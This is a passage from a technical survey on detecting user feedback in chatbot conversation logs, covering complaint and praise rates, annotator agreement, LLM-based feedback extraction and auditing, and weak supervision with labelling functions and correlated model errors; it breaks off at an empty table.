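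Long conversations don't necessarily make people unhappy. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), the researchers set the length of the conversation themselves. For questions that lent themselves to discussion, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.44 with three questions, 3.57 with five and 4.33 with seven. This fits the idea that complaints are more common in long conversations because dissatisfied people keep going, but a small experiment with one kind of question is weak support.

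People who stay don't always say that they are dissatisfied. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) studied messages whose writers had reported whether they were dissatisfied. In English conversations, writers reported dissatisfaction for 17.8% of messages. Peng and colleagues' 17% is close, but it measures negative feedback in a different group of people. The wording of the messages often gave little sign of dissatisfaction. Models that tried to detect it from the messages scored at most 15 percentage points above the 17.8% expected from guessing, on a measure where a perfect detector scores 100%.

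### Why praise is rare

The studies agree much more closely on how often users give praise than on how often they complain. Praise makes up 1% of WildChat follow-up turns according to Peng and colleagues and 1.7% according to Jin and colleagues, once opening requests are removed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about ten negative cases for each positive one by hand, and about fifteen with their extractor.

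They attribute this to what the user stands to gain, since a correction may get the user a better answer and thanks won't. Jin and colleagues point out that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Both explanations are plausible, but they are hard to tell apart in a log because the user's thanks are missing either way.

Schemes that allow only one label per message can also miss praise that comes with a new request, but they probably miss little of it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues labelled praise separately and still found only nine cases in 223 conversations.

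The ratio of complaints to praise is a poor measure of how often a model succeeds. In *MonitrLLM*, 70% of conversations with follow-ups had no reported failure, even though follow-ups were associated with difficulty.

### Does feedback increase as models improve?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users give more feedback as models improve, because people expect more of better models and talk to them more naturally. They compare a sample of LMSYS conversations with conversations from Hancock and colleagues' 2019 self-feeding chatbot. Petrak and colleagues had found 11 cases of feedback in a sample of 100 of the chatbot's conversations. The LMSYS sample had 92 in 223 conversations, or 41 per 100, excluding praise, which the older labels didn't cover. The 2019 sample contained 48 errors, so users had plenty of reasons to complain.

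This gap doesn't establish a trend. The 2019 users were crowdworkers paid to make small talk, and a strange reply in small talk may not be worth correcting. The LMSYS users were mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out models, often with tasks that had a right answer. The two teams also labelled the conversations for different purposes, since Petrak and colleagues were looking for reactions to errors. With only one dataset from each date, any of these differences could explain the gap.

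The two newer logs allow a rough check, because WildChat used OpenAI's models, while the most common model in LMSYS was the weaker Vicuna-13B. Among the first 1,000 conversations with a follow-up turn in each log, the extractor flagged 485 in WildChat and 454 in LMSYS. That difference could easily be chance, and the two groups of users were different anyway.

People's habits may also change more slowly than the models do. Hicke and Tomlinson followed Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024. Across the whole service, the number of messages per conversation rose by about half. It changed much less for individual users, and fell among moderately active ones. The overall rise came from new users with different habits. Hicke and Tomlinson did not track feedback, but longer conversations leave more room for it. A comparison of logs from different years could therefore show more feedback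 because different people had joined, even if nobody had become more willing to give it.

In contrast, *SWE-Together* (2026) found that more capable coding agents received fewer corrections. It turns real programming sessions into repeatable tests in which a language model plays the user. This keeps the tasks the same across agents, which isn't possible when comparing old and new logs, but a simulated user might not become more demanding with better agents, as a real user would.

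Real users still push back often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. The developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. They were early adopters using agents for long jobs, so comparing these rates with the WildChat figures can't show a change over time.

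Despite the frequent pushback, a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The most common type of user was an expert who kept the same goal throughout and corrected the agent's work in detail. Better agents may need fewer corrections on any given task, but users can respond by giving them harder tasks, so the total amount of feedback could rise or fall.

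## How accurately can people and models recognise feedback?

Researchers test a feedback extractor by comparing its output with people's labels, so its score depends partly on how well people agree about what feedback is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a second annotator to relabel the first 100 conversations in their LMSYS sample, 68 of which remained after filtering. The annotators' agreement (kappa) on whether something was feedback was 0.65. When both identified feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. Two members of Liu and colleagues' team labelled the same set of about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for feedback or no feedback, 0.74 for positive, negative or none, and 0.60 when they also chose among the four kinds of negative feedback.

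If two people each mark 15% of messages as feedback and their kappa is 0.65, each marks only about 70% of the messages the other marks. If one person's labels were treated as correct, the other's precision and recall would both be about 70%, which is a fairer standard for a model than 100%.

Liu and colleagues' annotators had a higher kappa with three labels than with two. Merging positive and negative feedback into one label can't reduce the number of messages on which two people agree, but it can lower kappa because it increases the number on which they would agree by chance.

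People don't always agree with their own earlier labels either, and their consistency can vary by label. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people who played Connect Four or Othello with help from an AI assistant. One of the researchers labelled what the players were doing in each message, and after a pause began to apply the "think aloud" label differently. The researcher then relabelled the first 65 messages without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the two attempts was only 0.40 for "think aloud", but at least 0.84 for every other label.

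### Extracting feedback with an open model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B each conversation and their five feedback categories, and asked it to copy out any feedback and name its category. A program discarded extracts that didn't appear in the user's messages or had an invalid category. During development, Mixtral did better than GPT-3.5 and another open model, Yi-34B. Adding worked examples to the prompt seemed to confuse it, probably because the conversations were long and it had trouble telling them apart.

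The researchers then compared the results with their 101 hand-labelled cases. Mixtral returned 134 extracts, of which 58 were correct, for a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.58. Only 38 also had the right category, which lowers precision to 0.28 and recall to 0.38. Mixtral never used the category for complaints without a correction, although the sample contained 13 of them, but it never confused positive with negative feedback.

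An extract counted as correct only if it lay inside a passage the annotator had marked and was at least half as long as that passage. If the annotator marked only "Thanks" and the model copied out "Thanks, now how do I plot it?", the extract would count as wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also considered many of the false alarms debatable. If half of the 76 false alarms were really feedback, precision would be 72%, which is close to what a second person might achieve. Nobody has published such a recount, so 43% remains the best estimate.

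The researchers tried to remove bad extracts by asking Mixtral to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, but it gave more than 96% of cases a 5. Even if every case rated below 5 had been wrong, removing them all would have raised precision only from 43% to about 45%. The actual gain would have been smaller, because most of them were "no feedback" answers or invented text, which the program already removed.

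### Why the overall rate can look right

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the extractor on all of LMSYS-Chat-1M and obtained 173,859 examples of feedback. If precision was the same as the 0.43 ± 0.05 they reported for the test, about 99,000 of these are wrong. The size of the test sample suggests that 0.05 is one standard error. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for precision is about 0.33 to 0.53, which corresponds to between 82,000 and 116,000 wrong examples.

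In the test, the extractor missed 43 of the 101 real cases and raised 76 false alarms. Because the misses offset more than half of the false alarms, it returned 134 extracts in total, only a third more than the number of real cases. Comparing the totals would therefore make the extractor seem much better than it was.

The matching rates of 34.5% for the hand-labelled conversations and the whole log are just as misleading. The hand-labelled conversations came from the beginning of the log, where the extractor's rate of 45.4% was again about a third too high.

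The effect is easier to see with a formula. If p is the true share of conversations with feedback, r is the share of those that the extractor flags, and f is the share of the other conversations that it flags by mistake, then:

flagged share = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report r or f for whole conversations, so suppose that r is 75% and f is 30%. With a true share of 34.5%, the extractor would flag about 45.5% of conversations, almost exactly the share it flagged at the beginning of the log. It would flag 34.5% if the true share were only 10%.

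The 10% is an illustration, since other values of r and f would also fit. But if the extractor's error rates were the same throughout the log, the true share for the whole log must be below the 34.5% found at the beginning. The formula also shows that errors shrink differences between logs. Here, a gap of 24.5 percentage points in the true shares becomes only 11 points in the flagged shares.

### Contradictory scores for GPT-4o-mini

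Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, with Don-Yehiya and colleagues' prompt and with their own longer prompt, which included worked examples. In the harder of their two tests, the model had to label every follow-up turn in a conversation. At distinguishing feedback from no feedback, it achieved 76.0% precision and 27.0% recall with the older prompt, and 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall with the new one.

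The new prompt's accuracy was 41.6% with two labels and 55.4% with three. Accuracy with two labels can't be lower if both scores come from the same answers to the same messages, because an answer that is correct when the choices are positive, negative and none is still correct after positive and negative are merged.

The detailed scores in the paper's appendix make it possible to work out what each test contained. For example, 33 correct detections, 59 misses, 21 false alarms and 24 correct "no feedback" labels reproduce all the two-label figures for the new prompt to within 0.01 percentage points. The same kind of calculation for the other tests gives these results:

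| Test of GPT-4o-mini | Accuracy | Share of items that are feedback | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, older prompt | 31.5% | 84% | 251, or a multiple |
| Two labels, new prompt | 41.6% | 67% | 137, or a multiple |
| Three labels, older prompt | 30.1% | 23% | 296, or a multiple |
| Three labels, new prompt | 55.4% | 25% | About 3,000 or more |

The tests evidently didn't use the same items, and the last one was several times larger than the whole hand-labelled set, which has fewer than 450 user messages. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but the share of feedback varies so much that the tests probably differed in their labels as well as their size.

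In the two-label test, the model with the new prompt flagged 36% of the items that were feedback and 47% of the items that weren't. Its kappa was about −0.09, slightly worse than guessing, and the older prompt's was about −0.08. It seems unlikely that the model recognises feedback backwards, so the scoring program may have compared some of its answers with the wrong messages, although the published figures can't confirm this. In the three-label test, always answering "no feedback" would have been about 75% accurate, compared with the model's 55.4%.

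On the easier test, the new prompt found 69.2% of the 107 follow-up turns that people had already identified as feedback, and the older prompt found 44.9%. Each turn was shown with only the preceding request and response. Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy rose from 41.4% to 81.1%, but this exaggerates the improvement because it counts 68 correct "no feedback" answers for the new prompt and none for the older one.

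A better prompt therefore probably helps GPT-4o-mini find more feedback, but these tests don't establish how often it is right on a whole conversation or whether it does better than Mixtral. Precision depends on how common feedback is in the test, since flagging every message would give 84% precision in the first test in the table and 23% in the third.

### Labelling other dialogue acts

Models have been tested for longer on dialogue acts in general. Stasaski and Hearst (2023), in *Pragmatically Appropriate Diversity for Dialogue Evaluation*, trained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, on labelled Switchboard calls. It chose the right label from 42 options 82% of the time. They then used it on written dialogues for English learners and checked 100 of its labels by hand, of which 85 were correct. With a sample that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

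More recently, researchers have mostly described the labels to a large language model instead of training a model. In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) gave GPT-4o definitions and examples of each act and asked it to label the replies of customer-service agents. It achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, of 0.771 with ten labels designed for booking services and 0.745 with a simplified set of ISO labels. They consider this labelling reliable because it beat random guessing, which scored 0.27 and 0.09, but that is a very low standard. One of the ISO labels was feedback, but the overall score doesn't show how well GPT-4o recognised it.

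Scores for individual dialogue acts can differ greatly from the average. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*, Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort the turns of everyday dialogues into four acts. F1 was 0.92 for giving information and 0.94 for asking questions, which together made up 87.9% of turns. It was only 0.63 for directives (the speaker wants the other person to do something) and 0.64 for commissives (the speaker commits to doing something). The average would therefore make the model look much better at finding promises than it is.

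Vasselli and colleagues also tested 15 labels of their own. On 105 turns, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.82 with one person and 0.77 with another, nearly as high as the 0.84 between the two people. While developing the labels, however, the researchers had removed those that annotators found hard to tell apart, such as "explain". People who label feedback can't always drop a difficult distinction, such as the one between clarifications and follow-up questions.

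Li and colleagues used three newer models, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, and kept each label that at least two of them chose. On a first sample of 60 messages, kappa with a human annotator ranged from 0.56 for questions about rules or concepts to 0.93 for requests for a solution. They then tested a second sample of 150 messages, which the annotator labelled without seeing the models' answers:

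| Act | Example | Messages marked by the person | Messages marked by the models | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution request | "What should I do now?" | 55 | 59 | 0.94 |
| Acknowledgement | "Thank you" | 12 | 14 | 0.75 |
| Proposing a move and asking about it | "Is column 3 good?" | 51 | 49 | 0.73 |
| Question about rules or concepts | "are there any threats on the board?" | 32 | 19 | 0.65 |
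| Thinking aloud | "If I go there, they can block my existing diagonal three" | 50 | 47 | 0.62 |
| Metacomment | "I lost comprehensively, following your advice" | 21 | 10 | 0.47 |

The two labels closest to user feedback are acknowledgements, which include thanks, and metacomments, which include complaints about the assistant's advice. The models did fairly well on acknowledgements. They did worst on metacomments, which they marked less than half as often as the person did. Both acts were rare, so the results are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.51 to 0.92 for acknowledgements and 0.21 to 0.68 for metacomments.

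The models also had trouble labelling the assistant's evaluations. When they labelled its feedback on players' ideas as positive, negative or neutral, their agreement was between 0.28 and 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Their agreement was 0.82 or higher on whether the assistant had named the best move. Even recent models seem to recognise requests and direct answers more consistently than judgements of quality.

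These results don't show whether training a small model works better than prompting a large one. RoBERTa's 82% and GPT-4o's 0.745 come from different conversations and labels, and GPT-4o could assign several labels to one turn. For feedback, Hancock and colleagues' trained classifier scored 0.84 for both precision and recall, much better than Mixtral. But it only had to detect dissatisfaction in small talk, and it was tested on the same kind of conversation it was trained on.

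### Judging the whole conversation

Another approach is to estimate whether the user was satisfied without identifying a particular piece of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User Satisfaction Rubrics), a 2024 method by Lin, Neville and colleagues, the closest work to their own. They say SPUR uses a closed commercial model to sort examples into two classes, while they use an open model to extract the feedback itself. They also judged their extracts partly by whether training on them improved a model, whereas Lin and colleagues evaluated the classifications directly.

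An extract is easier to check than a satisfaction estimate, because a reader can see whether the user wrote those words and whether they refer to the answer. A satisfaction estimate can use cues that no single phrase expresses, but it doesn't by itself show which response pleased or disappointed the user.

People disagree even more about whether the model completed the task than they do about feedback. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to label WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, then labelled 300 of them themselves without seeing its labels. Kappa was 0.25 between the two researchers, and 0.29 and 0.12 between GPT-4o-mini and each of them.

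The two researchers disagreed mostly about conversations in which the user had no definite task. If a user wrote only "Hi" and the model offered to help, one researcher tended to label the conversation completed and the other not completed. Hicke and Tomlinson concluded that the model's label mostly reflected how concrete the user's task was. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one researcher slightly more than the other researcher did, so human agreement isn't a strict upper limit for a model. But matching one researcher means little when the two agreed so poorly with each other.

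### How to audit a large extraction

A few hundred well-chosen extracts can give a useful estimate of how many of the 173,859 are wrong. The auditor should draw one sample from what the model flagged and another from what it didn't. The first is enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall also requires the second, which shows what the model missed.

Suppose a model flags 200,000 of a million follow-up turns. An auditor checks 400 flagged turns and finds feedback in 172 (43%), then checks 400 unflagged turns and finds it in 32 (8%). At these rates, the model found 86,000 cases of feedback in the whole log and missed 64,000. Its recall is therefore 86,000 out of 150,000, or 57%, and 15% of the turns contain feedback, compared with the 20% that the model flagged.

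The auditor has to reweight the sample by applying each rate to its own group before adding the results. Pooling the 800 checks would give a misleading feedback rate of 25.5% (204 of 800), because flagged turns make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the log.

Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels, so they needed to reweight their results. In this sample, the model agreed with one researcher on 52% of conversations and with the other on 39%. Reweighting raised these estimates to 72% and 81%, because most WildChat conversations are labelled "completed", and the model was usually right about those.

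The higher figures are correct for the whole log, but they don't make the labeller useful. The published numbers imply that the model labelled roughly 82% of conversations "completed", 13% "not completed" and 5% "partially completed". Someone who labelled every conversation "completed" would then agree with one researcher about 70% of the time and with the other about 92%. The model did only slightly better with the first researcher and clearly worse with the second. A developer looking for failures would want the conversations labelled "not completed", but the first researcher agreed with 59% of those labels and the second with 13%.

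For a rare label, a small error rate among the messages that models don't flag can matter most. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used models from the GPT-5.1 family to label 491,685 user messages about coding and writing. The models labelled 4.9% of the messages "constructive", meaning that the user tested, revised or extended an idea. On 600 messages that people checked, 100 for each combination of log and task, the models had an F1 of 0.922.

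Chen and colleagues also report two other measures of agreement for this audit, the Matthews correlation coefficient and Gwet's AC1, which were both about 0.84. AC1 is normally much higher than the Matthews coefficient when one label is rare, so the sample probably contained about as many constructive messages as others. Suppose that the models had labelled half of the sample constructive, and that 8% of the labels in each half were wrong. In the full data, the models would then have found about 22,300 constructive messages and missed about 37,400, for a recall of 37%. The true rate of constructive messages would be 12% instead of 4.9%. Recall would be much higher if most of the errors were among the messages labelled constructive, so an audit should report the error rate for each half separately.

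The margin of error depends on the number of checks, and the size of the log makes almost no difference. For a precision near 43%, the 95% confidence interval is about 10 percentage points either way with 100 checks, 5 points with 400, and 3 points with 1,000. In the example with a million turns, the estimate of 8% for unflagged turns has an interval from about 5% to 11%. That alone means recall could be anywhere from 50% to 67%, so extra checks would be most useful in the unflagged group.

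These intervals assume that the checks are independent, but checks on messages from the same conversation aren't, because a model that misunderstands one message from a user may well misunderstand the next. An auditor can allow for this by bootstrapping, which means perhaps 1,000 rounds of drawing whole conversations at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

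An audit can also miss a kind of error altogether. If a proportion e of items has a certain error, the chance that n random checks contain no example of it is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If an error affects 1% of items, there is a 37% chance that 100 checks will miss it and a 5% chance that 300 will. As a rule of thumb, if n checks find no errors of a given kind, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

Mixtral correctly labelled all 58 of its correct extracts as positive or negative, but the sample contained only 9 positive cases, so at least 49 of those extracts were negative. If the model had a 6% chance of labelling a complaint as praise, it would still get 49 complaints right about one time in 20. Users complain about ten times as often as they give praise, so at that error rate more than a third of the extracts labelled as praise could be complaints. The real rate may well be zero, but anyone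 who wants to train on the positive examples should check several hundred of them separately.

The same applies to errors concentrated in one kind of message. If sarcastic thanks made up 0.5% of the 173,859 extracts, there would be about 870 of them, and a random sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of containing none. An auditor who suspects such errors can search for likely cases and check them as a separate group, with its own weight.

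Auditors make mistakes too. They should label items without seeing the model's answer, since it is easy to accept a plausible label, and relabel some items later to see whether their standards have changed. Running several models can help them decide which items to check. When Li and colleagues checked whether 50 of the assistant's replies described the state of the board, the annotator agreed with the majority label on 31 of the 34 replies where all three models agreed, but on only 7 of the 16 where they disagreed. Disagreement between models was a much better warning than Mixtral's confidence ratings. An auditor who checks a larger share of the disputed items than of the rest has to give them less weight in the final estimate, or the extraction will look worse than it is.

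## Can rules and weak supervision replace hand labelling?

A few hundred hand labels are enough to audit an extractor, but training one can take thousands, and someone may have to relabel the data whenever the definition of feedback changes. Weak supervision is meant to avoid most of this work. People write several rough rules, run them over the whole log, and use a statistical model to estimate how reliable each rule is.

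Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, call each rule a labelling function. It labels an item +1 or −1, or returns 0 to abstain. It can be a text pattern, a database lookup, another model or a human annotator, and it doesn't have to be very accurate. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier improves with more unlabelled data at about the same rate as it would with more hand-labelled data. This is attractive for chatbot logs, which contain millions of unlabelled messages.

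*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into software. Users write labelling functions, and a label model estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree. The label model combines their votes into a probability for each item, and an ordinary classifier learns from these probabilities. The classifier can pick up wording that no labelling function covers. In one test, it had to find statements in medical abstracts that a chemical had caused a disease. All 33 functions abstained on a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, but the classifier labelled it correctly.

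### Four labelling functions for follow-up turns

Suppose a developer wants to find dissatisfied users in a log. A label of +1 means that the message expresses dissatisfaction with the previous answer, and −1 means that it doesn't. The developer writes four functions:

- Phrase match: vote +1 if the message contains "that's wrong", otherwise abstain.
- Similarity: vote +1 if the message shares at least 70% of its words with the user's previous request, otherwise abstain.
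- Thanks detector: vote −1 if the message contains "thanks", "thank you" or "ty", otherwise abstain.
- Prompt: ask a language model whether the message says or implies that the previous answer was wrong or incomplete. Vote +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and abstain if the model replies with anything else.

The table shows their votes on five possible replies to the code for reading a data file. The prompt's votes are guesses at how a language model would answer.

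| Follow-up turn | Phrase match | Similarity | Thanks detector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, it uses semicolons" | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "That's wrong, I get an error" | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The opening request, repeated | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| "Thanks, but that's wrong" | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The three simple rules all abstain on the semicolon message, although it is clearly a complaint. The developer could extend the phrase match to messages that begin with "No". *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020), which concerns voice assistants, lists "no, ..." and "I said, ..." among its signs of dissatisfaction. But the extended rule would also match "No, that's all". The repeated request gets one vote each way, so a majority vote can't label it.

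A lower similarity threshold catches more rephrased requests but also more new questions on the same subject. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) uses similar cut-offs in functions that choose the better of two responses. A function abstains when the difference between the responses is too small, which may make its remaining votes more accurate.

A prompt is usually more flexible but less exact than a pattern. In *Language Models in the Loop*, Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022) compared a pattern that matched the phrase "check out" in YouTube comments with a prompt that asked a model whether a comment contained those words. As a spam detector, the pattern had 100% precision and 45% recall. The prompt had 76% precision and 58% recall, because the model also answered "yes" to comments with a similar meaning.

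### How a label model learns accuracy without true labels

When labelling functions make errors independently, accurate ones agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use this to estimate each function's accuracy with a formula simple enough to work out by hand.

Let y be a message's true label, and let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the votes of three functions, where the label and each vote are either +1 or −1. The product v₁ × y is +1 when function 1 is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average, a₁, is the share of right votes minus the share of wrong ones. The function's accuracy is (1 + a₁) / 2, so a function that is right 90% of the time has an a₁ of 0.8.

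Nobody knows y, so a₁ can't be calculated directly. But y × y is always 1, which means that:

v₁ × v₂ = (v₁ × y) × (v₂ × y)

Suppose that the functions' errors are independent and that each function has the same error rate on complaints as on other messages. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

E₁₂ = a₁ × a₂

E₁₂ is the average of v₁ × v₂, which anyone can calculate from the votes. It is the share of messages on which the two functions agree minus the share on which they disagree. The other two pairs give E₁₃ = a₁ × a₃ and E₂₃ = a₂ × a₃. Multiplying E₁₂ by E₁₃ and dividing by E₂₃ leaves a₁ squared, so:

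a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃)

For example, if functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of messages, functions 1 and 3 on 70%, and functions 2 and 3 on 65%, the three averages are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Then a₁ is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, a₂ is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and a₃ is 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5. The accuracies are 90%, 80% and 75%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 25% would produce the same agreement, so the method must also assume that the functions are better than chance on average.

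The label model uses these accuracies to weigh the votes. A 90% accurate function is right nine times for every time it is wrong, and an 80% accurate one is right four times. Suppose function 1 votes "complaint", function 2 votes against and function 3 abstains. A majority vote would be tied, but the weighted votes give odds of 9 to 4 in favour of a complaint, a probability of 69%, if complaints are as common as other messages.

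Weighting matters only when functions disagree. In five Snorkel applications, where items received between 1.2 and 2.3 votes on average, weighting improved label accuracy by 0.1 to 7.0 percentage points over a majority vote. In a chatbot log, the three simple rules would abstain on most messages and leave only the prompt's vote, so there would be few disagreements for a label model to resolve.

The four functions also break the assumption of equal error rates. The phrase match and the similarity function only ever vote +1, so they agree whenever both vote, however often they are wrong. Treating "no match" as a vote of −1 doesn't solve this, because Hancock and colleagues' list of phrases, for example, would then be wrong about most dissatisfied messages and right about nearly all others. Some label models, including Dawid and Skene's from 1979, estimate a separate error rate for each class.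 These models suit such rules better, but their basic forms still assume independent errors.

### When functions share errors

Suppose that functions 1 and 2 often make the same mistakes, perhaps because both label sarcasm by its literal meaning. Their accuracies are still 90% and 80%, but they are both wrong on 7.5% of messages instead of 2%. They therefore agree more often, and E₁₂ rises from 0.48 to 0.70.

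The formula now gives a₁ as √(0.70 × 0.40 / 0.30), or about 0.97, so the estimated accuracy of function 1 rises to 98%. The estimate for function 2 rises to 86%. Function 3 hasn't changed, but its estimate falls from 75% to 71% because it doesn't share the others' mistakes.

The combined labels are even further off. If functions 1 and 2 vote "complaint" and function 3 votes against, the label model gives a probability of more than 99%, again assuming that complaints are as common as other messages, but the correct figure is 77.5%. A classifier trained on these labels would treat many wrong labels as near certainties.

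The Snorkel paper (Ratner et al.) describes an extreme case with five identical labelling functions that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A label model that assumes all ten are independent estimates the accuracy of the identical functions at 100% and that of the independent ones at 50%.

A fourth function can help reveal the problem, which three alone can't do. If function 4 is 70% accurate and independent of the others, using functions 1, 3 and 4 gives the correct estimate of 90% for function 1's accuracy, while using functions 1, 2 and 3 gives 98%. Fu and colleagues take the mean or median of such estimates. A developer could also treat a large gap between the estimates as a warning.

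*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) gives a method for finding dependencies between labelling functions from their votes alone, and Snorkel includes it. Ratner and colleagues tried it on 125 functions from workshop participants. Many of the functions were probably near-duplicates. When they accounted for the strongest correlations, the combined functions had an F1 of 56.6 out of 100, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's own set.

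### Several prompts, one language model

A developer who adds three rewordings of the same prompt is likely to create this problem, because the prompted model will probably mislabel the same messages each time. The label model will rate the prompts highly because they agree. If the thanks detector disagrees with them, the label model will treat it as inaccurate even when it is right.

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) extracted information from hospital notes with a label model that combined 96 language-model votes, 8 text patterns and 15 rules based on diagnosis codes. The votes came from three versions of a prompt for each of 32 possible findings, while the patterns and rules together averaged less than one per finding. The researchers then used the combined labels to choose the best prompt version, but this comparison can't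 reveal an error that all three versions share.

Errors may be more independent when the prompts contain different questions. Smith and colleagues asked, for instance, whether a comment told the reader to do something and whether it mentioned the writer's own channel. With the open model T0++, the errors were only weakly correlated, but with Babbage, a small version of GPT-3, the answers were strongly correlated, so different questions don't guarantee independent errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (2024) uses the language model's ratings of how similar the prompts are to estimate their dependencies. That could catch near-duplicates, but dissimilar prompts can still fail on the same message.

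Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate that the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

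Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. At this correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent judges at judging how pairs of sentences were logically related, and using more than five models added almost nothing. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

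*CARE* (2026) treats each prompt or model as a labelling function and tries to correct for hidden influences that they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions. If two models both accept a statement and its negation, both are wrong about whichever one is false. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared errors without any true labels. The real rate can be much higher, because models can also make the same mistake without contradicting themselves.

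Combining different kinds of evidence is safer. *SALUS* (2026) looks for wrong answers in tests of turning questions into database queries, using the results of running a query, the query's structure and how well it matches the question. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing a voting method on trusted examples before applying it to new data, which usually means labelling some examples by hand.

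### Why praise is harder

Praise is so rare that a labelling function can be about 99% accurate without ever detecting it. Suppose 1% of messages are praise, and two functions each find 80% of it and wrongly flag 1% of other messages. If their errors are independent, about 98% of the messages that both flag are praise.

If we add a useless function that always votes "not praise", the formula estimates its accuracy at 99.3%, compared with 98.8% for each useful function. When both useful functions flag a message, the useless function's vote gets more weight than either of theirs. Even if the label model uses the correct rate of praise, 1%, it gives this message only a 33% chance of being praise.

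A label model with separate error rates for each class would avoid this mistake, but it needs enough examples of praise. In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 100 would be praise. If two functions each found 30% of these, they would overlap on only about nine, too few to estimate the error rates well.

Good labelling functions can find some examples of a rare class. In one Snorkel application, 4.1% of the candidates were genuine chemical reactions. The combined functions had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 21.6%. A classifier trained on their labels had a precision of 87.0% and a recall of 39.2%, so it still missed most of the reactions.

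### How many hand labels can rules save?

Ratner and colleagues spent a day teaching biomedical researchers to use Snorkel and asked them to write functions that found married couples in news articles. The resulting classifiers had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for classifiers trained on seven hours of hand labelling, or about 2,500 labels. These classifiers learned the task largely from scratch. Pretrained language models need far fewer labels, so the advantage would probably be smaller now.

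*WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 120 variants of weak supervision on 22 datasets. No method was consistently best, and a simple majority vote was one of the two ways of combining votes that the paper recommended for classification. Good labelling functions came close to hand labels on Yelp reviews, where the best method was 95.5% accurate, compared with 97.1% for hand labels. The gap was wider for sorting questions by type, at 82.4% compared with 96.7%.

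Some of the datasets required marking particular words in a text, much as Don-Yehiya and colleagues extract spans of feedback. On these datasets, Fu and colleagues' method had an average F1 of 38.6, compared with 64.4 for a majority vote. This may be because most words belong to no category, which creates the same kind of imbalance as the rarity of praise does.

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues argued that weak supervision was often unnecessary, because a classifier trained on 50 hand labels did as well or better on many standard datasets. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results. When sorting questions by type, 50 hand labels gave 91.1% accuracy, compared with 67.8% for weak supervision. But the team considered the standard datasets too easy and assembled harder ones.

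They measured how many hand labels a classifier trained on hand labels alone needed to match one that also used labelling functions. On four of six older datasets, it needed fewer than 200. It needed more than 1,000 to match it at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types or Amazon reviews into 31 product categories. Because the classifier that used the functions also trained on the same hand labels, the experiment shows how much the functions can add to hand labels, but not that they can replace them. Adding the functions raised accuracy on the bank questions from 23.6% to 56.5% with about 60 hand labels, but only from 84.9% to 86.5% with 1,000.

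Feedback schemes usually have two to six classes, like most of the easier datasets. But their classes also tend to be uneven in size, like those of Claude9, one of the harder datasets. Claude9 contains sentences from websites' terms of service, and more than 90% of them belong to one class. The table shows results with all 200 available hand labels, scored by the average F1 across classes, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

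| Training data for Claude9 | Average F1 |
|---|---|
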